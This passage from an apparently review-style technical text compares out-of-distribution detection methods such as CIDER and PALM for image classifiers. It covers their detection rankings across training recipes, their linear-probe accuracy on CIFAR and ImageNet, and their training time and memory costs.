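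Burapacheep and Li's experiments with INK, described earlier, were less favourable to CIDER, which did slightly worse than KNN+ in every comparison.

A much larger study, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), indicates that such rankings can depend on the training recipe. It compared 21 detection scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different augmentation, pretraining and schedules, and found that the best score varied with the recipe. None of the networks was trained with CIDER or PALM.

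Krumpl and colleagues also found that average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard network, then declined slightly for networks trained with more advanced recipes. Methods such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, compressed the features and increased the overlap between ID and OOD images. A loss that improves detection with one recipe may therefore help less with another, and results from a single network and score are weak evidence for a general ranking.

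### Accuracy and training cost

CIDER's classification accuracy is close to that of ordinary training. Ming and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features CIDER had learned and obtained 75.35% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.11% for SupCon and 74.59% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies were 94.58%, 94.53% and 94.21%, in the same order.

The 0.76-point gain over ordinary training on CIFAR-100 depends on a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues reached 77.25% with an ordinary ResNet-18, which is smaller than Ming and colleagues' ResNet-34 and trained for half as long, with a different learning-rate schedule and five times the weight decay. CIDER might also improve with better training settings, but its published accuracy is below that of a well-trained ordinary classifier.

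Fine-tuning can reduce classification accuracy. In the HamOS experiments on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76.69% for the pretrained classifier to 75.09% after fine-tuning with CIDER and 74.67% with PALM. On ImageNet-1K, accuracy was 76.52% with SSD+, 74.10% with PALM and 73.12% with CIDER, so CIDER was more than 3 points less accurate than SSD+ and did not improve detection.

Lu and colleagues report that PALM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is better than or competitive with that of other methods. The 2026 paper on high-frequency injection reports 73.54% for a retrained PALM, but that figure comes from assigning each image to the nearest class centre instead of training a linear classifier. The two procedures can give different accuracies for the same network, so the figure does not show that PALM is less accurate than CIDER.

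Training from scratch with a spherical loss takes several times as long as ordinary training, mainly because it uses more epochs and two altered versions of each image. At the speeds Lu and colleagues measured on one RTX 3090 graphics card, 200 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-100 take about 41 minutes. PALM and CIDER usually train for 500 epochs, which take 2 hours 46 minutes for PALM and 3 hours 17 minutes for CIDER.

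PALM uses negligibly more memory than CIDER. Lu and colleagues report that it has 1.2% more parameters, but that figure is consistent with 512-dimensional prototypes. The actual prototypes have 128 dimensions, so the true increase is about 0.3%.
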